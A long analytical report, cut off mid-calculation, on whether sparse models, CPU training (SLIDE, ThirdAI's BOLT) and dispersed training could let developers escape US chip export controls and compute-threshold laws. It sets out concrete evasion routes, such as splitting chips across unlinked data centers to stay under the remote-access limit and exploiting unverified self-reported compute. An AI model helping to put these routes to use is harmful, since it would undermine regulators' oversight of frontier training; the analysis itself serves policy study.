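# Could sparse, CPU-based and decentralized training escape chip-based AI governance?

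## What do chip-based AI rules control, and how might training escape them?

Chip-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware used to train it. A modern AI model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, through a very long series of calculations, and training one of the largest can take months on tens of thousands of specialized chips. Governments use this dependence on chips in two ways. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which countries and companies can buy the most powerful chips. The European Union and several US states attach legal duties to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations.

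Both kinds of rule are based on the assumption that building a leading model requires many advanced chips, usually gathered in a few very large data centers. Four technical developments challenge that assumption: sparse models, which skip part of their arithmetic; training on processors that the controls do not cover; training spread over distant machines; and algorithms that reach the same result with less computation.

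### Why governments regulate chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing and quickly send them abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for regulating compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) restates the core of it. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips, so governments can exclude buyers. The number of operations used in training can serve as a proxy for capability, so legislators can write a numerical threshold into law.

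Sastry and colleagues also point out that a few governments can regulate most of the world's supply of leading chips through a few firms. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Ansari thinks this advantage is temporary because other countries are working to build their own chip industries.

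*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains why some lawyers favor basing rules on training compute. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model. Regulators can check the figure afterwards. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that training at the European threshold would cost $7–10 million, and at the main American threshold ten times as much.

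Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a rough stand-in for that because the amount needed for a given ability changes as methods improve. The law journal article acknowledges this and treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" that needs regular updating.

### How to count training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate that describes a chip or a data center. Some legal commentary confuses the two. The law journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

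For a language model, a simple formula gives the total to a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model performs about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

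Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that has become a common unit of measurement, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that peak. At that rate, training the model would require about 2,600 H100s for 100 days.

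The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are also accelerators. The central processing unit (CPU) in an ordinary computer or server can do the same arithmetic, but much more slowly.

There is no agreed rule about which operations count toward the total. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The EU's definition also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the same model can have a lower figure in a research database than in a filing to the EU.

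### Export controls: who can get the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export rules. Its definition of a controlled AI chip turns on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The text in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

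TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves TPP unchanged. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

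A chip falls into the stricter of two tiers if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of silicon. Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell small, efficient chips that each stay under 4,800 and let the buyer combine them. The second tier covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips, and a separate entry covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that accelerators depend on.

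Chips rated below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers, so many gaming cards are not controlled. BIS rates chips by their speed on full matrices, even though some accelerators run faster on matrices that are partly zeros and manufacturers often advertise that higher speed. The definition names graphics processors, TPUs and several other types of chip, but coverage depends on performance, and an ordinary CPU is too slow to be covered.

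Since early 2025, the rules have changed mostly in who can receive these chips. BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it. In April, the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December 2025, President Trump went further and said China could buy the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

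The rule that carried this out appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Previously, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to ship such chips to China. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule also requires that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half of what American customers have received, that a US laboratory test the chips before they leave, and that the buyer screen anyone who uses them remotely. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for more powerful chips.

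Such permission does not guarantee that chips will be shipped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, but then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason and announced no plans for further shipments.

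The newest change concerns rented chips. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore legally use one in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, now requires exporters to get a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center supplying significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

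"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a full year at 40 percent of peak speed, slightly more than the example model needs. The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which the rule defines as facilities networked to share resources and work as one. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

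### Compute thresholds: which models carry duties

A compute threshold imposes certain duties on a developer once a model's training exceeds a stated number of operations, whatever hardware was used. It does not restrict which chips the developer can own.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Ansari, writing in April 2026, gives 10^25 as the figure still in force and mentions a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26. Article 51(3), which Harned quotes, directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds when "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make it necessary. The Act also allows a model to be classified as high-impact on the basis of benchmarks and other indicators.

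President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It required reports from developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) in a single data center with very fast internal networking. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

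States have since adopted the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version covered models that had both passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed a substantially rewritten version that follows California's definition of a covered model instead.

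According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

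In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a much stricter rule, an international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, a 100-day training run needs about 29,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP, 2,900 to reach 10^25, and only 290 to reach 10^24. Hiding 290 accelerators is much easier than hiding 29,000, so a method of evasion that is hopeless against California's threshold might seriously threaten such a treaty.

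### How training might escape

The technical developments offer three ways to escape the rules. A developer can train with fewer operations, use chips that the controls do not cover, or spread the chips across many locations. Each method affects the two instruments differently.

| Route | Methods | Effect on export controls | Effect on compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations | Sparse models, better algorithms | A limited supply of chips goes further | The total falls, so a capable model can stay under the line |
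| Uncontrolled chips | CPUs, gaming cards, accelerators made in China | The developer needs no US license | The total stays the same, but export records no longer reveal the hardware |
| Dispersed chips | Training across several data centers or over the internet | No new chips, but small lots become useful together | The total does not fall, but it becomes easier to hide |

Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model replaces it with a sparse model of the same size that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. Since N in the formula stands for the parameters in use, training compute falls from 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below even the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and the developer has hidden nothing. How much the saving matters depends on whether the sparse model is as good as the original. Export controls also lose some force, because the developer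 now needs about 260 H100s for 100 days instead of 2,600, but it still has to obtain those 260.

Now suppose the developer keeps the original model but trains it on ordinary CPUs, which need no export license. The total is still 9 × 10^24 operations, so the developer's duties under a law based on operation counts do not change. Chinese accelerators have the same effect for a different reason. Some are fast enough to meet the American definition, but the United States cannot refuse a license for a chip that a Chinese company makes and sells in China.

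Finally, the developer could divide the 2,600 H100s among ten data centers in different countries. Each site's 260 chips would have a combined TPP of about 4.1 million, well below the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. The ten sites together would have 41 million, so a Chinese customer would be far over the limit if the sites count as linked. But if ten unrelated companies rent out the machines and none knows about the others, it is less clear that the definition fits, or that any of the companies would have the "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement.

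Spreading training across several sites does not change the number of operations, and a developer who reports honestly has the same duties as one who uses a single large data center. But it makes a developer who does not report harder to catch. For example, Harned pointed out while Executive Order 14110 was still in force that its cluster provision covered only single data centers, so a developer could avoid that reporting duty by training across several smaller ones. Under the remaining laws, much depends on honest reporting whether or not training is dispersed because, according to Ansari, neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

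A developer can also combine the routes, for instance by training a sparse model on gaming cards in several cities. The most useful combination depends on which rule the developer faces. An American company can buy as many H100s as it can afford, so it gains nothing from using uncontrolled chips. It could avoid New York's reporting duties only by using less training compute or hiding how much it used. A company in Shanghai is restricted in which chips it can buy, and New York's threshold matters to it only if it wants to offer its model in New York.

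## How much computation does sparsity save?

The example of the 100-billion-parameter model assumed that using a tenth of the parameters for each token cuts training compute to a tenth. The arithmetic is right, but the sparse model may be worse than the original, and the chips may not finish ten times sooner. Mixture of experts, the most successful kind of sparsity, cut the number of operations about sevenfold in the best direct comparison at equal quality. The other kinds have saved far less, and every kind, including mixture of experts, tends to reduce training time by less than it reduces operations.

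### Where the zeros come from

Almost all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies the numbers representing a token, called activations, by the layer's parameters, called weights, and adds up the products. If a weight or an activation is zero, so is the product, and a computer could in principle skip that multiplication. Most sparsity methods target the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) puts these blocks' share of the operations in larger models at over 80 percent. Most of the remaining operations are in attention, which relates each token to the ones before it.

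The oldest method is pruning. A developer trains a full network, deletes the weights closest to zero, and trains a little longer so that the remaining weights can adjust. This reduces the compute needed to run the model but not to train it, because the full network has already been trained. To save training compute, the developer has to prune earlier or start with a sparse network.

Two methods called SET and RigL do the latter. They start with a random set of connections, then periodically remove the weakest and add the same number elsewhere. SET chooses the new ones at random, while RigL chooses those where a change would reduce the model's error fastest. In *Rigging the Lottery* (2019), which introduced RigL, the swaps happened every 100 training steps and stopped about three quarters of the way through. Networks trained this way benefited significantly from extra training steps, which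 use up part of the computation saved.

Nvidia's chips since the A100 support one pattern of zeros, called 2:4, in which at most two weights in each group of four neighbors are nonzero. The chip stores those two weights and their positions, selects the two matching activations, and multiplies only those pairs, which halves the number of multiplications.

Activations can be zero too. Many networks set the negative outputs of feed-forward units to zero, so which units are inactive varies from token to token. Cetin and colleagues added a small penalty on large activations during training, which made more than 99 percent of the units inactive for a typical token with negligible loss of quality.

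Sparse attention saves computation in a different part of the model. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention compares each token only with a window of recent tokens or a selected few. Zhao, Deng and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek warn in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that a fixed window weakens reasoning over long texts. The saving matters most for long documents. At the lengths usual in pre-training, these comparisons are a small part of the total computation, and the formula 6 × N × D leaves them out.

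Mixture of experts (MoE) leaves out whole blocks instead of single numbers. The designer replaces a feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024), the router compares the token's activations with a stored vector for each expert, converts each comparison to a score between 0 and 1, and picks the eight experts with the highest scores. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and adds the output of one shared expert that every token uses.

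If the router sent most tokens to the same few experts, the others would learn little and the chips holding them would sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adds a correction to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters in each layer of the model. A typical layer has 11.5 billion parameters and 256 experts that a token can be routed to. Each token uses eight of those experts, the shared expert and the attention block, which together hold about 0.58 billion parameters, or about 5% of the layer.

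### Why scattered zeros save little time

A GPU gets most of its speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. An ordinary tensor core operation can't skip a lone zero in a block, so the zero takes as long to multiply as any other number. *Libra* (2025), a paper on sparse multiplication for GPUs, describes an extreme case in which only one of the eight values in each column isn't zero, so only 12.5 percent of the tensor core's work is useful. A GPU also has more flexible circuits that can skip individual zeros, but their peak speed is much lower.

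Skipping zeros also adds work, because the software must record where the non-zero values are, fetch the matching entries from memory, and divide uneven work among thousands of parallel circuits. Cetin and colleagues, who work at Sakana AI and Nvidia, say that official sparse routines often run slower than dense ones on modern GPUs.

Their own experiment shows how much of the theoretical saving can be lost in practice. They wrote custom GPU code to skip the 99 percent of units that were inactive. One of the nine matrix products in their feed-forward block still has to run in full, since its result determines which units are active. If feed-forward blocks account for 80 percent of the operations, skipping nearly everything else in them should make training more than three times as fast. The measured gain was at most 21.9 percent. Part of the reason is that the tokens with the most active units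 often have orders of magnitude more than the average, so the code has to keep a dense fallback for them.

The 2:4 pattern is regular, so it avoids this problem. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that it nearly doubles the speed of large matrix multiplications. Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta measured speedups of 1.4 to 1.5 times in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026). They calculate that training a 405-billion-parameter model would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because the pattern doesn't speed up the rest of the network.

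Sparse training can also lower a model's quality. When the Meta team kept both feed-forward weight matrices of a 1-billion-parameter model in the 2:4 pattern throughout training, the model's loss (the average error in predicting the next token) rose from 2.758 to 2.844. They recovered the lost quality by running half the training steps sparse and half dense. They also used a second format that packs inactive units into blocks the chip can skip. They estimate from timings of individual multiplications that the combined method makes training 1.35 times as fast.

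For a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a factor of 1.39, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the run. Only 10,000 of the 48,000 steps were sparse. Even if those steps had taken no time, the run would have been only 1.26 times as fast as 48,000 dense steps. The figure for the smaller model is therefore safer to use.

MoE suits GPUs much better because each expert is itself a dense block. The software collects all the tokens bound for one expert and multiplies them together, so the tensor cores never see the parameters that the router left out. (Ordinary processors lose less on irregular work, which is the idea behind SLIDE, a training method for CPUs.)

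### The 18-fold saving of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Had every parameter taken part, the same formula would give 6 × 10^25, or 18 times as much.

Other published figures are consistent with the lower total. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 for the whole run. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion per second, around a third of the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers.

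But 18 is too high an estimate of what sparsity saved, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would very likely be better than DeepSeek-V3. In a small experiment in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, an MoE model with 85 million parameters lost clearly to a dense model of the same size, which did about 93 times as much arithmetic per token. The MoE model did overtake a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token.

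A fair comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and the dense model that matches its performance with the least training computation. That model would have far fewer than 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues give figures for two existing dense models. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen takes 394 billion operations per token to train, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama takes 2,448 billion. Qwen therefore used 1.6 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3, and Llama about 10 times as much. DeepSeek's benchmarks put V3 ahead of other open models, which suggests that Llama is the better match. However, the three companies used different data and training methods, so the difference can't all be attributed to sparsity.

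### Measured savings at equal quality

Scaling studies avoid that problem. Researchers train many models under the same conditions and fit a formula that predicts loss from size, data and sparsity.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, measured the effect of pruning in 48 language runs and 112 vision runs. They pruned gradually, starting a quarter of the way through training and finishing at three quarters. A model that had lost 75 percent of its weights performed like a dense model with about 2.2 times as many parameters as it had left. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but saves little in training because the network starts out dense and four times its final size. By their formula, even on ideal hardware that skips every zero, training the pruned model takes 2.1 times as many operations as training a dense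 model of its final size, compared with 2.2 times for the equally good dense model. Pruning half the weights saves slightly more, about 14 percent of training operations.

Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the savings from MoE most directly, in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained more than 300 models and defined "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. At every compute budget they tested, loss kept falling as they reduced the share of active experts to 0.8 percent.

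They then checked their formula with a larger pair of models, both trained on 1 trillion tokens. The MoE model had 17.5 billion parameters and used 0.85 billion for each token, while the dense model had 6.1 billion. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01. The MoE model scored slightly higher on average across the benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0) but much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). Although it had 21 times as many parameters as it used for each token, it reduced computation by a factor of only a little over seven compared with the equivalent dense model.

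In these fits, leverage increases with the training budget. Extrapolating the formula to DeepSeek-V3's design and budget gives a leverage of somewhat more than 10, but that budget is hundreds of times the compute used for the test pair. If sparsity saved a factor of 7 to 12, an equally good dense model would have taken roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers disagree about how MoE's advantage changes with scale. In 2022 Clark and colleagues concluded that it shrinks as models grow. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to a fixed dataset, since the best MoE model for a given compute budget uses fewer parameters per token and needs more text than the best dense one. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) supports the point about data. MoE models that used 10 million parameters per token performed worse than dense models when trained on 200 million tokens, the usual amount for that size, but better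 when trained on 4 billion.

The extra text doesn't all have to be new. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) found that a well-chosen MoE model can beat a dense one with the same total parameters and compute, and that repeating data can make up for the MoE model's greater need for data.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) derives that weight sparsity changes the constants in the scaling formula but not the exponents, which determine how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Sparse weights would therefore save a developer the same fraction of compute in a large training run as in a small one.

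### From operations to chip time

All these savings are measured in operations. Tian and colleagues say they leave out memory and communication. In the Amazon study *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law to MoE models with up to 79 billion parameters and combined it with a model of how fast real clusters run them. When they counted only operations, they too found that the sparsest model they could consider was always the best. On 512 GPUs, however, that model would take 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. If the same penalty applied to Ant Group's model, its sevenfold saving in operations would become about a fourfold saving in chip time.

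A small cluster may not be able to train the sparsest models in the time available. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that 32 Nvidia B200 chips running for five days could not complete the planned 3.3 × 10^21 operations on models with more than 96 percent of their parameters inactive. A less sparse model would end with a lower loss than the 98.5 percent sparse one that looked best in theory. The timings are predictions, with average errors below 15 percent when checked against real training runs.

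Memory is one reason for the slowdown. A token may use 37 billion parameters, but the cluster has to store all 671 billion because the next token may use different ones. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.3 terabytes, enough to fill 17 H100s. Training also requires storing gradients and other running values for each parameter, which makes the total several times larger.

The other is communication. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so activations had to travel to the chosen experts and back in almost every layer. Without countermeasures, the run would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation. DeepSeek overlapped the two and limited each token to four servers, but still relied on links of 160 gigabytes per second within a server and 50 between servers. A one-gigabit internet connection carries 0.125 gigabytes per second. Methods for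 training over such connections often send only part of each model update. This is also called sparsification, but it reduces traffic, not computation.

### What sparsity changes for the rules

When a rule uses a compute threshold, a developer gets the full benefit of MoE's compute savings. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A dense model of the same quality would have taken 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so sparsity alone probably kept DeepSeek-V3 below the threshold.

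This saving is much harder to achieve a second time. Tian and colleagues already called MoE "a dominant architecture" in July 2025, so the compute totals of many leading models include the saving. It also contributes to the yearly efficiency gains that researchers measure, so a forecast that added a separate discount for sparsity would count it twice. Further savings would have to come from making MoE models even sparser. By the Ant Group formula, halving the share of active experts from 3.1 percent would save about another quarter of the operations at a budget of 10^22 FLOP. The Amazon results suggest that slower execution would offset some of that.

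Sparsity substantially weakens any export limit based on cluster size, because it reduces the chip time needed to train a model of a given quality. A data center with about 760 H100s, just under the November 2026 limit for Chinese customers, could perform the training operations for DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. An equally good dense model would take the same data center two to four years. But the customer would still need hundreds of controlled chips with fast links between them, and a competitor with 100,000 chips can also use sparsity.

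If leverage does grow with budget, the competitor gains even more from it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds the same pattern in efficiency improvements generally, with most of the gains depending on scale and having favored developers with more compute. A developer training on CPUs or on machines spread across several cities is in the worst position to use MoE, because the method saves arithmetic but requires more memory and more traffic between chips.

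## Can ordinary processors replace AI chips?

A CPU can skip the scattered zeros in a sparse network far more easily than a GPU can. If CPUs could train sparse networks as well and as quickly as GPUs train dense ones, export controls would cover the wrong chips. In published tests, CPUs have beaten GPUs at training one unusual kind of network, but they are far behind for large language models. To perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 15,000 to 116,000 CPUs, depending on the type, compared with about 2,900 H100s. The fastest of those CPUs contain circuits made for AI, and some of them appear to need a US export license.

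### How SLIDE works

*SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019), from Rice University and Intel, makes the best-known case for CPUs. It builds on the observation that only a few units in a very wide layer respond strongly to any one input, so most of the arithmetic is wasted. The hard part is finding those units without first computing all of them.

SLIDE finds them by locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function turns a long list of numbers into a short code, and a locality-sensitive one tends to give similar lists the same code. In one version, the software multiplies the list entry by entry with a random list of +1s, 0s and −1s, adds up the products and keeps only the sign. If the angle between two lists is θ, their signs agree with probability p = 1 − θ/π.

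One sign says little, so the software joins K of them into a code, which labels a "bucket" in a table. It builds L such tables, each with its own random lists. The chance that two lists share a bucket in at least one table is

1 − (1 − p^K)^L

Chen and colleagues used K = 9 and L = 50 for one dataset. With those settings, a unit whose weights lie at 36 degrees to the input has a 99.9 percent chance of sharing a bucket with it, and a unit at right angles has a 9 percent chance. Among units with weights of similar size, a smaller angle means a larger activation, so a lookup mostly returns units with large activations.

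Training then goes as follows:

1. The software hashes the weights of every unit and files the unit's number in the matching bucket of each table.
2. For each training example, it hashes the layer's input and looks in the matching buckets, taking the tables in random order until it has enough units.
3. It computes the activations of those units and treats all the others as zero.
4. It passes the error back through the active units only, and adjusts only the weights that connect them. If 1 percent of the units in each of two neighboring layers are active, it changes 0.01 percent of the weights between them.
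5. From time to time it files the units again, because their weights have changed. The first refiling comes after 50 steps, and the intervals then grow as the changes become smaller.

Each CPU core works on its own training example and updates the shared weights without waiting for the others. Two cores occasionally change the same weight at once, but so few units are active that this happens too rarely to do harm.

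### What the benchmarks compared

Chen and colleagues tested SLIDE on two recommendation tasks. In Amazon-670K, the network predicts which of 670,091 products a shopper might want, and in Delicious-200K, it chooses labels for web bookmarks from a set of 205,443. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 units, followed by an output layer with one unit for each product or label. More than 99 percent of the computation was in the output layer, and SLIDE computed fewer than 0.5 percent of that layer's units for each example.

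The team ran SLIDE on a server with two 22-core Intel Xeons and trained the same network on one Nvidia V100 GPU with TensorFlow, Google's standard training software. SLIDE reached any given accuracy 1.8 times faster on the bookmarks and 2.7 times faster on the products. Better use of the CPU's memory and vector instructions raised the speedup on the products to 3.5 times. Accuracy improved by the same amount per training step on both machines, so the whole gain came from faster steps. The team also tried a common shortcut on the GPU, computing only a random sample of the output units. This method needed 20 percent of the units for decent accuracy and still leveled off below SLIDE, so choosing the right units clearly helped.

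Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues, again working with Intel engineers, made SLIDE up to 7 times faster than the original version on the same CPU (*Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, 2021). Most of the gain came from storing data so that neighboring values arrive from memory together. The table gives the paper's speeds relative to a V100 GPU running TensorFlow, whose speed is set to 1. The third task, Text8, is to predict the words next to a given word in Wikipedia text.

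| Task | TensorFlow, 48-core CPU | Original SLIDE, 48 cores | Tuned SLIDE, 48 cores | Tuned SLIDE, 112 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-670K | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| WikiLSHTC-325K | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Text8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 15.5 |

In tests by Daghaghi and colleagues, the original SLIDE was slower than the V100 on the Amazon task, whereas the first paper reported that it was 2.7 times faster. Daghaghi and colleagues used different CPUs and larger batches of training examples. They increased the batch sizes because those in the first paper limited precision to about 32 percent, when more than 35 percent was possible.

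The TensorFlow column is more informative because it shows ordinary CPU software coming within about a quarter of a V100's speed, even though the V100 can do many times as much arithmetic per second. SLIDE was therefore compared with a GPU that must have spent most of its time on something other than arithmetic. Daghaghi and colleagues also say they did not try to run SLIDE's algorithm on a GPU.

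### Would the result carry over to advanced AI?

If ordinary processors could replace AI chips, governing AI through chips would become much harder. Almost every organization with a server room owns CPUs, and there is a large second-hand market for them. Governments would have to deal with Intel and AMD more than with Nvidia, and monitor far more hardware. They would also have to consider scientific supercomputers. By one rough estimate, Japan's Fugaku, which runs entirely on CPUs, could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, in under a week if the software could be adapted to it.

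The main reason for doubt is that SLIDE works best when nearly all the computation is in one enormous output layer, whereas most of a language model's computation is in other layers. In Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, the output layer holds about 2.1 billion parameters, so skipping it completely would save half a percent of the computation. A developer could instead apply hashing to the feed-forward blocks, which account for about 80 percent of the operations, but even skipping them entirely would make training at most five times faster.

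Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. Critics of the 2019 test complained that it compared a top-of-the-range CPU with a mid-range GPU, and that the CPU server was no cheaper. But that GPU, the V100, was Nvidia's best data-center GPU until the A100 replaced it in 2020, so the complaint about the GPU fits the 2021 test better. *BOLT* (Meisburger, Lakshman and colleagues, 2023) later compared a commercial version of SLIDE with an A100. The software comes from ThirdAI, a company founded by SLIDE co-author Anshumali Shrivastava. It roughly matched the A100 on three tasks with very wide output layers, running on a rented 16-core machine that cost between a third and a tenth as much.

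Even if sparse algorithms outperform dense ones, CPUs may not be the best chips to run them on. SLIDE's results compare a sparse algorithm on a general-purpose chip with a dense algorithm on a chip made for dense arithmetic. A chip made for the sparse algorithm would probably outperform both, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. Custom chips gain less on programs that branch a lot, and for cryptocurrency calculations designed to resist custom chips, the best ones are typically only about three times better than general-purpose chips. But SLIDE runs well in parallel, and a company spending many millions of dollars on training would pay for a chip that was only three times better.

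A developer would therefore choose CPUs only if better chips were unavailable and the algorithm needed so little computation that CPUs were enough. Export controls or a treaty could make better chips unavailable. Whether CPUs are enough depends on the algorithm, and SLIDE remained a niche method while the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread through most of AI within about three years. Mixture of experts has meanwhile brought SLIDE's central idea to GPUs, using a router instead of hash tables to select whole blocks rather than single units.

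### From recommendations to language models

ThirdAI aimed well beyond product recommendations. Cervin Ventures' *Introducing ThirdAI’s BOLT Engine* (2021) says that BOLT needs at most 1 percent of the usual computation, and that even older CPUs could train billion-parameter models faster than an A100. ThirdAI also announced a recommendation model with 1.6 billion parameters trained only on CPUs. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the parameters in such a model sit in tables that the software looks up rather than multiplies. Recommendation systems built for GPUs had already reached trillions of parameters.

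Some of ThirdAI's comparisons used weak baselines. In a test described in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Accelerating large-scale neural network training on CPUs with ThirdAI and AWS Graviton*, the company's BOLT software finished training in 935 seconds on Amazon's Graviton3 CPU, while PyTorch, a standard training program, took 5,130 seconds on an Nvidia T4G, a low-end GPU.

In September 2023 the company released BOLT2.5B, a language model with 2.5 billion parameters. ThirdAI (2023) reported training it on 40 billion tokens in 20 days, using ten Intel Sapphire Rapids CPUs. A dense model of that size would take

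6 × (2.5 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

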